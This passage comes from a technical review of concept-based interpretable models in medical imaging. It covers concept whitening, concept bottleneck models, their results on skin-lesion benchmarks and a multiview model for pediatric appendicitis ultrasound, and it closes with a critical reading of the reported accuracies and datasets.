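Two things make this possible. First, purity depends on a single score for each map, but the later layers receive the whole map and can use the pattern within it. Second, uncorrelated axes can still depend on each other. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, x and x² have a correlation of zero, even though x determines x².

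This made the final layer's weights misleading. Digits 1 and 2 matter equally for the task, but the weight on the "is a 1" axis was 0.874 and the weight on the "is a 2" axis was 0.056. A reader would wrongly conclude that only the 1s mattered. The network had eight channels and many runs were unsuccessful, so this is a harsh test of a method that its developers tried on networks with hundreds of channels. But the mechanism does not depend on network size.

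A broader comparison came to a similar result. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, measure how well each learned concept predicts every true concept and compare this with how well the true concepts predict each other. Both sets of AUROCs form a k × k matrix, π_learned and π_true, and their *Oracle Impurity Score* is

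OIS = (2/k) × ‖π_learned − π_true‖

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose two concepts are independent, so each true concept predicts itself with an AUROC of 1 and the other with 0.5. If the learned streaks score predicts streaks at 0.95 and the veil at 0.8, and the learned veil score predicts the veil at 0.9 and streaks at 0.7, the OIS is 0.38. A score of 0 is ideal. Unlike a test for correlation, this measure does not penalise a model when the true concepts are themselves related.

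Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that CBMs had the lowest impurity on artificial images of simple shapes. Concept whitening was at least as impure as methods that learn without concept labels, even when the researchers used only the pooled score, and its impurity was higher still with the full maps. These images are much simpler than medical scans, but the result contradicts the idea that labelled concept examples are enough to produce pure axes. The impurity measure is still in use, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

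### Named axes without a bottleneck

The main difference from a CBM is that the label still depends on every axis. In a layer with 512 channels and seven aligned concepts, the later layers also receive 505 unnamed axes. The network could compute its diagnosis almost entirely from those, however well the seven named axes align with their concepts. In the skin lesion test described in the next section, the most important axis was an unnamed one.

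| | Concept bottleneck model | Concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Concept data | Labels on the diagnosis images, in the original version | Separate example images for each concept |
| Effect on the earlier layers | Trains them to predict the concepts | Indirect, through the rotation |
| Result for each concept | An estimated value | A map of responses, with no set cut-off for "present" |
| Inputs to the diagnosis | Named concepts only | All axes, named and unnamed |
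| Correcting a concept | The user overwrites one value | No standard procedure |

The last row matters most to the radiologist who wanted to remove a bone spur and see the new grade. She could set the whole spur map to zero, but zero is the average response after whitening, so it doesn't mean the spur is absent. The other axes would also act like a very large side channel.

Chen and colleagues present concept whitening as a way to see how a network builds up a concept from layer to layer and whether it needs the concept at all. They don't claim that it explains individual diagnoses. For their purpose, it has a practical advantage over a standard CBM because it can be added to a working network at almost any depth. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) notes that concept activation vectors are even more lightweight, needing as few as 30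 examples per concept, but don't guarantee what happens when somebody intervenes on them. Mahinpei and colleagues' results suggest that concept whitening guarantees less than its concept-aligned axes imply.

### When findings really do occur together

Medical findings are often correlated for good reasons. Spurs and joint space narrowing, for example, are correlated, so scores that tracked both accurately would be correlated too. Whitening forces the axes to be uncorrelated, so at least one of them can't track its concept accurately.

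Concept whitening can still align its axes closely with moderately related findings. If two findings have a correlation of 0.6, two uncorrelated axes can reach an average correlation of 0.95 with their own findings. If the findings have a correlation of 0.95, the highest possible average drops to 0.81. If two sets of examples have the same whitened average, the best axes lie 45 degrees to either side of it. Both concepts then score equally on both axes, so the scores do not distinguish them.

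Concept whitening requires the axes to be uncorrelated across positions in the maps, not across whole images, which makes the restriction somewhat less strict. A spur at the edge of the bone and a narrow gap in the middle of the joint can produce responses in different places, so their maps may be uncorrelated position by position even if both findings usually appear on the same x-ray. Chen and colleagues found that a photograph of a person in bed scored highly on both the "person" and "bed" axes. Working by position relaxes the restriction less in deep layers, where each position covers a large part of the image.

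Correlated concepts also cause problems in methods that don't use whitening. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-hoc Concept Disentanglement* that the concept activation vectors for "beard" and "necktie" are similar in a dataset of celebrity photographs, because the two often appear together in pictures of men. This makes either concept hard to interpret on its own.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict, giving "airplane" and "sky" as an example. They propose grouping related concepts into topics. The covariance matrix would then be block diagonal instead of the identity. With two topics of two concepts each, and a correlation of 0.6 within each topic, it would look like this:

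| | Spurs, thigh bone | Spurs, shin bone | Artefact, left edge | Artefact, right edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurs, thigh bone | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Spurs, shin bone | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Artefact, left edge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Artefact, right edge | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Under this proposal, spurs on the two bones could remain correlated with each other, but both would be uncorrelated with the artefacts. Directions within a topic could again lie close together, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Someone also has to decide which findings share a topic. Chen and colleagues did not test the proposal in 2020.

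### Later variants

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, arrange the concepts in a tree. They used 9,173 agricultural photographs with 21 concepts, including "apple" and, below it, varieties such as Fuji and Melrose. Their alignment objective rewards high scores for a concept's images on that concept's axis and on the axes of its subtypes. Another loss keeps sibling concepts a minimum distance apart, but closer to each other than to more distant relatives. They update Q after every 30 batches.

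Ordinary concept whitening failed to separate the Fuji and Melrose apples. Nearly all the test images, whatever they showed, gathered in the same corner of a plot of the two axes. The hierarchical version spread them out as expected. The original method does not always fail on similar concepts, however. Chen and colleagues observed that their network could distinguish "bus" from "car" even in an early layer.

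Dai and colleagues report an accuracy of 69.5% for the full hierarchical model, compared with about 69.2% for ordinary concept whitening on the same type of network. The results varied by three to four points over five runs, so they do not show that either method is more accurate. Dai and colleagues conclude that their method does not reduce accuracy, but their comparison does not include a network without concept whitening.

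The most recent variant comes from a group that includes Cynthia Rudin, one of the method's original developers. *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability* (Barton, Le and colleagues, 2026) divides the layer into a separate subspace for each broad concept, an idea close to the 2020 proposal. Detailed concepts then compete for axes only within their own subspace. In bird photographs, for example, "blue wing" and "blue tail" belong to different parts of the body, but the original method has no information about this. A subspace can also contain unlabelled axes. A reader can at least tell that an unlabelled axis in the "wing" subspace relates to wings, while the original method gives no such information about its unlabelled axes.

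Other researchers have used the layer in networks that do not process images. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021) applies it to models that infer what another agent is thinking. In *Explainable AI in drug discovery* (2023), Proietti, Ragno and colleagues adapt it to graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and use known molecular properties as the concepts. They report that the new layers improved both classification and interpretability on several standard datasets. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) uses a similar design for crystals and places the layer just before the output.

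*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines whitening with a bottleneck in a network that controls several agents at once. The network has units for named concepts and extra units without names, and it whitens all of them together so that the extra units are less likely to repeat the concepts. This method needs no separate rotation step. The network whitens through Newton iterations, which the developer can stop early, for example after two, to leave some correlation between related concepts.

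## Skin lesion diagnosis

Dermatology became the main test bed for concept models because it has named findings, such as those on the seven-point checklist, and public images that experts have labelled with them. A dermatologist can also check most findings in the same image the model receives. But the labelled findings differ between public datasets, and some of the largest datasets include diagnoses but hardly any labelled findings.

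### Derm7pt, SkinCon and the ISIC archive

Derm7pt, which Kawahara and colleagues described in 2018, contains 1,011 dermoscopic images with labels for the seven checklist criteria. The images cover 20 diagnoses, but Wang and colleagues use only the 827 that show a melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole). This subset therefore doesn't test whether models can recognise the other kinds of lesion that clinicians see. The labels in this version are also simplified to yes or no, so "not atypical" covers both a normal pigment network and the absence of one.

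SkinCon takes its roughly 3,200 pictures from a larger collection called Fitzpatrick 17k. Most studies use only the 22 most common of SkinCon's 48 concepts. The model classifies each picture as a malignant growth, a benign growth or a condition that is not a growth. Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues describe SkinCon as dermoscopic, but the paper that introduced Fitzpatrick 17k calls its pictures clinical images, which in dermatology usually means ordinary photographs. The concepts are consistent with ordinary photographs, since papules (small bumps), ulcers, crusts and redness are all visible to the naked eye. None of the seven checklist criteria is among the 22 concepts, so a good score on SkinCon is not evidence that a model can recognise a criterion such as a blue-whitish veil.

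The archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) is much larger, and studies draw different subsets from it. The 2017 challenge provided 2,000 images, and the 2018 version has 10,015, with seven diagnoses. The archive records some facts, such as the patient's age and the lesion's size, but Chen and colleagues point out that it does not label irregular borders. Researchers who want to train a bottleneck on these images therefore have to get their concepts elsewhere.

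Scores on all these datasets measure only how well a model matches the recorded labels. For lung nodules, Wang and colleagues average several radiologists' ratings to deal with disagreement, but they train their skin models on a single yes-or-no label for each concept. If a second dermatologist would reverse one label in ten, a model that agreed with her on every image would score only 90%. Concept scores on Derm7pt and SkinCon therefore combine this kind of disagreement with the model's mistakes.

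### Whitening with age and size

In their 2020 work on concept whitening, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify skin lesions as malignant or not. They used 9,058 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive, 80% for training and the rest for testing. They call these "histopathology images", presumably because a laboratory had examined tissue from each lesion. The two concepts were "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm".

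The network with concept whitening reached a balanced accuracy of 72.26%, averaged over different positions for the new layer, compared with 71.65% for the standard network. Chen and colleagues suggest that whitening may have helped training, because dermoscopic images look alike and many channels in the standard network's sixteenth layer had correlations close to 1. That is plausible, but the difference is too small to need an explanation. With about 1,812 test images, sampling error would be around one percentage point if the two classes were equally common, and it would be larger here because they were not.

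The age axis separated its concept better than directions fitted to an ordinary network did, while all methods separated size about equally well. The two axes mattered much less to the diagnosis. Shuffling the age values between images left the loss almost unchanged, and the size axis ranked about 128th among the layer's 512 axes.

The most important axis, number 76, had no assigned concept. To find out what it responded to, Chen and colleagues took the ten images that scored highest on it, covered small patches of each in turn and recorded where covering a patch reduced the score most. These patches lay along the edge of the lesion more consistently than those for six other axes. Irregular borders are a known sign of melanoma, so the researchers propose asking a physician to label them and giving them their own axis.

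This is a sensible way to look for a missing concept, but the evidence is weak. Every lesion has a border, so an axis that responds to borders may not distinguish irregular ones from smooth ones. The researchers also judged the pattern by eye, from ten images per axis.

Chen and colleagues chose age and size as concepts because the archive already recorded them. Both are weak clinical concepts, since neither describes what makes a lesion look malignant. A dermatologist can read the patient's age in the file, but she cannot check it in the image as she could check for streaks. Measuring a lesion's size requires a scale, because a 5 mm mole at higher magnification can fill as much of the frame as a 10 mm one.

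The result for age also does not mean that age is irrelevant to melanoma. The network may even have used the patient's age, since other axes could encode information about it.

### Aligning an axis with part of a lesion

Using findings such as streaks as concepts creates a new difficulty for concept whitening, because one lesion often shows several findings and Derm7pt has no boxes around them. The everyday photographs that supplied the earlier concept examples did have boxes. The example images for "irregular streaks" may therefore also contain a good deal of atypical pigment network.

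Suppose the layer produces a map with 49 positions. Streaks occupy five positions at the edge of the lesion and give a value of 4 in one direction. A pigment network occupies 20 others and gives a value of 2 in a second direction, at right angles to the first. The averages over the whole map are 20/49 = 0.41 in the streaks direction and 40/49 = 0.82 in the network direction. If all the streaks examples had these values, the alignment step would turn the "streaks" axis to 63 degrees from the streaks direction and 27 degrees from the network direction.

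Hou and colleagues proposed concept-attention whitening in 2024 to deal with this problem. The method keeps the whitening and the rotation but adds a mask for each concept to select the image regions that seem relevant to that concept.

1. One branch trains the network to diagnose the lesion, with a whitening layer inside it.
2. A second branch learns the masks from labels for whole images, so nobody has to draw outlines.
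3. The program computes the rotation from the masked activations of the concept examples.

In the example, a perfect mask would keep only the five positions with streaks. Their average is 4 in the streaks direction and 0 in the network direction, so the axis would correctly point in the streaks direction.

The labels limit how precisely a mask can isolate a finding. If streaks and an atypical network usually appear together in the training images, a mask that covers both can predict the "streaks" label almost as well as one that covers only the streaks. Even with masks, whitening still requires the axes to be uncorrelated, even though the findings may be correlated, and the diagnosis still depends on the unnamed axes.

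### Scores on Derm7pt

The broadest comparison on Derm7pt comes from the 2024 preprint by Wang and colleagues. The 2026 version of their model finds its extra concepts differently, so the figures below apply only to the preprint. All models in the table use the same 827 images, and those that predict the checklist concepts use the same seven labels. The researchers divided the images into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five tests.

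| Model | Concept AUROC | Diagnosis accuracy | Diagnosis F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept complement model, two extra concepts | 0.84 | 88.2% ± 1.6 | 85.6% |
| Concept complement model, no extra concepts | 0.83 | 85.9% ± 1.4 | 83.1% |
| Standard CBM | 0.82 | 85.9% ± 1.9 | 82.2% |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.70 | 79.7% ± 1.8 | 76.6% |
| Post-hoc CBM with a side channel | – | 78.6% ± 2.8 | 75.5% |
| Post-hoc CBM | – | 75.8% ± 2.0 | 71.1% |
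| Black box (Inception-v3) | – | 86.5% ± 2.5 | 83.1% |

The standard CBM, which predicts the seven concepts and then the diagnosis, loses no measurable accuracy on this dataset. It is within 0.6 percentage points of the black box, a difference much smaller than the variation between the five tests. The post-hoc CBM, which is limited to what an existing network has already learned, loses almost 11 points, and its side channel recovers less than three of them.

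The concept complement model's lead over the black box is less secure. Its diagnosis AUROC is 0.02 higher with two extra concepts, but only 0.002 higher with three and 0.01 higher with five. Wang and colleagues chose their training settings by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best. They do not mention using separate validation images for this step, so the best scores may be somewhat too high.

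Accuracy for the same method also varies widely between papers. The standard CBM that Skirzyński and colleagues trained on Derm7pt was almost 17 points less accurate than the one in this table, and it remained less accurate even with up to five corrections per lesion. Differences in data preparation and training may explain the gap, or the uncorrected concept scores in the table's CBM may carry information about the diagnosis beyond the seven findings.

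The comparison lacks a simple baseline that adds up each lesion's checklist points from the clinicians' labels and applies the threshold of 3, without training a model. The result would show how much of the diagnosis the seven recorded findings can explain, and how much a learned head adds to the checklist.

### Scores on SkinCon

Two studies with similar methods allow a closer comparison on SkinCon. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a ResNet-50 and 3,205 images, split into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Wang and colleagues used an Inception-v3 and 3,230 images, divided into five parts. Both studies kept 22 concepts and the same three diagnostic categories. The first four rows of the table are from Yang and colleagues, and the rest are from the 2024 preprint.

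| Image encoder | Model | Concept AUROC | Diagnosis AUROC | Diagnosis accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | HyperCBM, all concept labels | 0.62 | 0.80 | 77.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Concept embedding model | 0.62 | 0.78 | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard CBM | 0.62 | 0.69 | 72.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Black box | – | 0.78 | 77.9% |
| Inception-v3 | Concept complement model, three extra concepts | 0.82 | 0.85 | 80.0% |
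| Inception-v3 | Concept complement model, no extra concepts | 0.81 | 0.83 | 79.4% |
| Inception-v3 | Standard CBM | 0.62 | 0.80 | 78.4% |
| Inception-v3 | Energy-based CBM | 0.65 | 0.69 | 78.8% |
| Inception-v3 | Post-hoc CBM | – | 0.69 | 72.5% |
| Inception-v3 | Black box | – | 0.80 | 77.5% |

Rows with the same encoder can be compared directly, but comparisons between the two groups are riskier. The two groups' black boxes perform about equally well and their standard CBMs detect concepts equally poorly, yet the AUROC of the CBMs' diagnoses differs by 0.11. HyperCBM leads its black box by only 0.02, so details of how a team implements a standard CBM can matter more than the improvement the team is testing.

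The reported accuracies make the models look better than they are. Yang and colleagues report the same accuracy for the standard CBM, 72.43% with a standard deviation of 1.21, whether it was trained with 10%, 40% or all of the concept labels. This is hard to explain unless the model gave every image the same diagnosis, presumably the most common one. If so, about 72% of the test images have that diagnosis, and the black box is only 5.5 points more accurate than a model that always gives it.

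About 29% of the predictions from Shin and colleagues' model were still wrong after they had corrected every concept. If the SkinCon images they used had the same mix of diagnoses, the model did about as well as always giving the same answer. That would not be surprising, because a papule or a crust can occur in many conditions, harmless or not, whereas the checklist criteria exist to identify melanoma.

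The concept scores are the weakest part of the results, with an AUROC of only 0.62 for both standard CBMs. Yet the standard CBM with the Inception-v3 encoder matches its black-box counterpart at diagnosis, so its scores probably carry information other than the findings they are named after. Another explainable model, AEC, has the highest diagnosis accuracy in the preprint, 80.2%, but a concept AUROC of just 0.59.

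The concept complement model is the exception, with a concept AUROC of 0.82. It reaches 0.81 without the extra concepts, so they do not explain the improvement. Its separate adapter for each concept may help, as Wang and colleagues argue, but an improvement this large needs independent confirmation. Yang and colleagues do not include this model in their comparison.

### Results on PH2 and ISIC

The remaining results come from datasets that are very small or have no expert concept labels on individual images. Each row below compares a concept model with a black-box model from the same study. The rows use different tasks and measures, so they cannot be ranked against each other.

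| Images and task | Source of the concepts | Measure | Concept model | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2, two diagnoses | Expert labels, 8 concepts | F1 | 77.1% | 95.0% |
| HAM10000, melanoma or nevus | Table of findings per disease, 25 concepts | F1 | 77.7% | 85.9% |
| ISIC 2018, seven diagnoses | Criteria from a language model | Balanced accuracy | 87.8% | 87.3% |
| ISIC 2017, malignant or benign | Image-analysis tools | AUROC | 0.775 | 0.784 |
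| ISIC 2017, melanocytic or not | Image-analysis tools | AUROC | 0.917 | 0.912 |

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues (2025) supply the first two rows. On PH2, the standard CBM is 18 points behind the black box even though it was trained on expert labels. Variational information pursuit did much better with the same labels, reaching 90.0%. It uses one concept at a time instead of all of them and chooses each based on the earlier results, so it can avoid concepts that it detects badly. Most of the gap on PH2 therefore seems to come from how the CBM uses its concepts rather than from the concept list.

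PH2 has only 200 images, which is too few for precise comparisons. The study appears to have used a test set of 40 images, since the pretrained models' concept accuracies are all multiples of 1/320 and each image has eight concepts. With 40 test images, one wrong diagnosis lowers diagnostic accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

The study uses 7,818 images from HAM10000, a larger collection. ChatGPT estimated how often each of the 25 concepts occurs in each disease. The CBM trained on these estimates trails the black box by 8 points, and variational information pursuit narrows the gap to 6. These images have no concept labels, so the study cannot test whether the predicted concepts are correct.

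*MVP-CBM* (2025) reports that its concept model beats a vision transformer by half a point on ISIC 2018, with standard deviations of about 1.2 points. Its lead over the study's other black box, a ResNet-50 that scores 80.3%, is 7.5 points. Comparing against a weaker black box can thus hide a concept model's shortfall. The concept model also starts from an encoder trained on medical images and captions, an advantage the transformer may not have had.

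In the same study, removing the loss that trains the concepts lowers balanced accuracy from 87.8% to 78.8%. This suggests that the concepts matter, but the study has no expert labels, so the training targets presumably follow from each image's diagnosis. If so, the concept loss mainly gives the network the diagnosis a second time, in more detail.

The tool-based model of Liu and colleagues (2026) performs about as well as its black box on both ISIC 2017 tasks. Another network in the study takes the original image as input and learns, as a side task, to reproduce the tools' maps, such as those of the lesion outline or the pigment network. Its AUROC on the malignant-or-benign task was 0.658, well below the 0.775 of the model that diagnoses from the maps alone. On knee x-rays, by contrast, a model that learned the concepts as a side task slightly outperformed the black box.

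Without further training, general vision-language models were not useful for diagnosing skin lesions. Even MedGemma, which is designed for medicine, had an AUROC of 0.444 when classifying lesions as malignant or benign, slightly worse than guessing.

The accuracy gap between concept-based models and black boxes has closed on Derm7pt, where the concepts were designed for the diagnosis and experts labelled every image. It has also closed on SkinCon and ISIC 2018, but with concept scores that are either poor or unchecked. It remains wide on PH2 and HAM10000. None of these results shows that a model can match a black box using only accurate concept scores.

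### Findings that the models miss

Averages over all concepts can hide a failure on one that matters. On PH2, when it had no labels on individual images, the CBM of Nahiduzzaman and colleagues performed poorly on irregular dots and globules (F1 of 47.6%) and on an atypical pigment network (61.1%), two melanoma signs that are both checklist criteria.

In their ablation, the model's average probability for an atypical network in melanomas was 0.00 without the loss term that ties predictions to the table of findings per disease. With the term, it was 0.97, exactly as in the table. But F1 for the finding was still only 61.1%, so the model had learned how common the finding is without reliably learning which lesions have it.

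On SkinCon, Wang and colleagues found that the standard CBM did much worse on some concepts than on others, and they single out brown hyperpigmentation (darkened patches) and erythema (redness). The complement model has separate adapters meant to prevent this, and its scores were more even. Some of the 22 concepts appear in just over 50 images, which may also lower their scores.

### Other clinics and darker skin

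These benchmarks give a dermatologist little evidence of how a model would perform on her own patients. Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each train and test on images from the same collection. Liu and colleagues do the same for skin, but they test their lymph node model on images from a hospital that was not in its training data. The skin models can therefore rely on a camera, a type of lighting or a clinic's habit that helps them in both training and testing but not elsewhere.

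Random splits may add to this. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues mention keeping all of a patient's skin images in the same split, as Koh and colleagues did with knee x-rays, so some lesions in the test set may also appear in the training set.

The evidence on skin tone is just as limited. SkinCon's images come from Fitzpatrick 17k, which is named after a scale that divides skin into six types, from very pale (I) to very dark (VI). Researchers could therefore report concept and diagnosis scores for each skin type, but neither of the two SkinCon comparisons above does so. An overall AUROC would barely change if a model failed on a small group of patients.

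Concept models give a particular reason to check performance across skin tones. Redness and brown patches are differences in colour between a finding and the skin around it, and redness in particular can be hard to see on dark skin. Wang and colleagues found that the standard CBM detected these two concepts badly, but the published averages do not show whether skin tone is the cause. If it is, a dermatologist could correct the missed redness in a CBM only if she knew to look for it, because the explanation would list redness as absent.

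## Ultrasound: appendicitis in children and breast lesions

The skin models diagnose a lesion from a single photograph, but an ultrasound examination of a child's abdomen usually produces several images, none of which shows every finding. In *Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis*, Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues (2024) adapt the concept bottleneck to such examinations. They also published their data, and another team has since used it to train a black-box model with much higher reported accuracy.

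### Many images, one list of findings

The data cover 579 patients aged 0 to 18 who were admitted to the Children's Hospital St. Hedwig in Regensburg, Germany, with suspected appendicitis between 2016 and 2021. Each patient has between 1 and 15 images, for a total of 1,709. Some images show the appendix, while others show the bowel, lymph nodes or reproductive organs. The findings are recorded for each child rather than for each image.

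A standard CBM predicts every concept from one image. That cannot work for an image of lymph nodes, which contains no information about the wall of the appendix. Running the model on each image separately would produce up to 15 lists of findings and 15 diagnoses for the same child. The multiview CBM of Marcinkevičs and colleagues instead combines the images before it predicts any concepts:

1. The same network, a ResNet-18, turns each image v of child i into 512 features: hᵢᵛ = h(xᵢᵛ).
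2. A fusion step r combines these lists into a single list of 512 numbers: h̄ᵢ = r(hᵢ¹, …, hᵢⱽ), where V is the number of images of that child.
3. A small network s converts the combined list into nine concept probabilities: ĉᵢ = s(h̄ᵢ).
4. The task head f, which has one hidden layer of five units, computes the label: ŷᵢ = f(ĉᵢ).

The simplest fusion step averages the features across images, but this dilutes a finding that appears in only one image. If a feature that responds to free fluid has a value of 8 in one image and 0 in three others, the average is 2. If it is 0 in 14 others, the average is about 0.5. The alternative is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the images in order and updates a running summary, so it can learn to retain the 8. However, its diagnoses depend on the order of the images, which a user would have to get right.

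The training loss gives more weight to the less common label for each concept, which discourages the model from always predicting that rare findings are absent.

### Nine findings, most of them hard to detect

Marcinkevičs and colleagues chose findings that doctors had recorded before any operation and that a physician confirmed were detectable on ultrasound. The table gives the AUROC for each finding, averaged over ten training runs, for models that also predict the diagnosis. All three models use sequential training, and both multiview models use an LSTM. The last column is for the semi-supervised version, which adds unnamed features.

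| Finding | Share of children | Standard CBM, one image | Multiview CBM | Semi-supervised multiview CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix visible | 76% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Free fluid in the abdomen | 43% | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Abnormal layers in the appendix wall | 14% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Target sign (rings around a fluid-filled centre) | 13% | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Inflamed surrounding tissue | 33% | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
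| Enlarged, inflamed lymph nodes | 21% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Thickened bowel wall | 8% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Stool impacted in the colon | 6% | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Gas in the bowel | 15% | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Using all the images raises the average AUROC from 0.52, close to guessing, to 0.66. Only the visibility of the appendix scores above 0.75, and no model in the table detects a thickened bowel wall. The list of findings a doctor reads would therefore contain many errors.

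The LSTM matters most for visibility, where averaging the features gives an AUROC of only 0.61. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that the LSTM benefits from the rough order in which doctors took the images. It could also use the number of images, which is lost in averaging, and doctors may save more images when they can see the appendix.

The researchers also filled in missing values as "absent", so when the model detects a finding that a child does have, the detection may be counted as an error.

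### Keeping unnamed features apart from the findings

The nine ultrasound findings may not cover everything in the images that matters for the diagnosis, so the semi-supervised version adds a side channel of five unnamed features, z. A second set of networks computes these features from the same images and is trained without concept labels. The head then receives 14 numbers instead of nine.

To stop the unnamed features from simply repeating the findings, Marcinkevičs and colleagues use an *adversary*, a network that tries to work out the concept values from z. Training has three steps:

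1. They train the concept predictor and freeze it.
2. They alternate between two updates. One trains the adversary to recover the concepts from z. The other trains the unnamed features and a temporary head to minimise L_Y − λ × (the adversary's loss), which rewards features that predict the label but leave the adversary guessing.
3. They freeze the features as well and train a new head on the concepts and z together.

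If one of the five features starts to vary with the target sign, the adversary learns to predict the sign from that feature, and the adversary's loss falls. This raises the total loss unless the feature improves the diagnosis enough to compensate, and the weight λ determines how much improvement is needed.

The stated goal is for z and the predicted concepts to be independent among children with the same label, but the adversary does not receive the label. A feature that predicts appendicitis well also carries some information about every finding that accompanies appendicitis, so the penalty discourages some useful features along with the redundant ones. Correcting a concept leaves the unnamed features unchanged, unlike in residual stochastic CBMs.

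### Diagnosis, treatment and severity

Marcinkevičs and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether the child had appendicitis, whether the surgeon chose to operate, and whether the appendicitis was complicated by an abscess, dead tissue or a perforation. They tuned the models by cross-validation on 90% of the data and tested them on the other 10%, about 58 children. The black-box models that take all of a child's images have the same architecture as the multiview CBM but were trained without concept labels.

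| Model | Diagnosis AUROC | Diagnosis AUPR | Treatment AUROC | Severity AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Black box, one image | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Black box, all images, averaged | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Black box, all images, LSTM | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Standard CBM, one image | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Multiview CBM, averaged | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
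| Multiview CBM, LSTM | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Semi-supervised multiview CBM, averaged | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Semi-supervised multiview CBM, LSTM | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged children who have appendicitis, and recall is the share of children with appendicitis whom the model flags. Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually reduces precision. The AUPR summarises precision across all cut-offs.

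Unlike the AUROC, the AUPR depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a model flags 80% of children with appendicitis and 40% of those without it. If 75 of 100 children have appendicitis, the model flags 60 of them and 10 others, so its precision is 86%. If only 20 of 100 have it, the model flags 16 of them and 32 others, and its precision drops to 33%.

About three quarters of the test children had appendicitis, so random scores would give an AUPR of about 0.75. An AUPR of 0.92 is about two thirds of the way from there to a perfect 1, while the single-image black box's 0.88 is about halfway. Every child in the study was already in hospital with suspected appendicitis, and the same model would have a lower AUPR in a group with a smaller share of cases.

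The semi-supervised model's advantage over the black-box models is also uncertain. The test set had roughly 43 children with appendicitis and 15 without, so an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06. The reported standard deviations, 0.03 and 0.06 for the two semi-supervised models, come from retraining on the same children and do not include this sampling error. Marcinkevičs and colleagues fairly claim only that performance is comparable.

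The models' probabilities are less useful than their rankings. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so lower is better. The two semi-supervised models score 0.20 and 0.19 for the diagnosis, while giving every child a 75% probability of appendicitis would score about 0.19. The researchers acknowledge that their models need calibration, and that catching most cases of appendicitis meant wrongly flagging more than 30% of the other children.

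The multiview CBMs in the table predicted treatment less well than the model that used one image. The researchers had previously found that the best predictor of treatment was peritonitis or guarding (a tensing of the abdominal muscles), which doctors assess by physical examination, not ultrasound. Severity was hard to predict because only 97 of the 579 children had complicated appendicitis. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.77 for severity using simple measurements of image texture, so neural networks had no clear advantage on that task.

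### How the labels favour one finding

Pathologists confirmed the diagnosis in the children who had surgery. Marcinkevičs and colleagues labelled the other 345 children as having appendicitis if the appendix was at least 6 mm wide and at least one of two standard clinical scores was 4 or more. This rule supplied 151 of the 383 positive labels.

An appendix has to be visible to be measured, so a child without surgery whose appendix was not visible would presumably be labelled healthy, whatever the cause of the pain. Part of the link between "appendix visible" and appendicitis therefore comes from the labelling rule. The models also detect "appendix visible" better than any other finding.

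The rule also uses information that the models lack. Preparing the images removed their scale, so a model cannot determine whether an appendix is 5 or 7 mm wide, a difference that can decide the label.

### Correcting the findings

As in the knee study, a program made the corrections, this time in random order. For diagnosis, the AUROC rose steadily with the number of corrections but did not exceed about 0.85 for any model. The semi-supervised model improved only slightly, even after all nine corrections. Corrections also improved the predictions of treatment, where the single-image CBM overtook both multiview models, but made no visible difference to those of severity.

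With the recorded findings, the AUROC is about 0.85, well above the black boxes' 0.76. The strict multiview CBM therefore seems to lose more accuracy from detecting the findings poorly than from having too short a list. The unnamed features may partly make up for the poor detection. The adversary is meant to separate them from the *predicted* findings, so they could still respond to free fluid that the concept predictor missed. A doctor would then see "no free fluid" on the list even though the diagnosis took the fluid into account.

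The comparison with the black-box models is not quite even. The doctor who recorded the findings could move the probe and look again, so the findings may reflect more than the saved images show.

Marcinkevičs and colleagues put a diagnostic model online, where users can upload several images, compare the predicted findings with those of earlier patients, and set any finding to 0 or 1. The online tool uses the multiview CBM without unnamed features, so users can check every finding used in the diagnosis. The AUROC of 0.80 does not apply to this version.

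### A black box with 93% accuracy

*Pediatric Appendicitis Detection from Ultrasound Images* (Hosseinabadi and Sharifi, 2025) reports an accuracy of 93.44% and an AUROC of 0.95 for a ResNet-50 trained on the Regensburg data. At first sight, these results suggest that the concept models perform far below what is possible.

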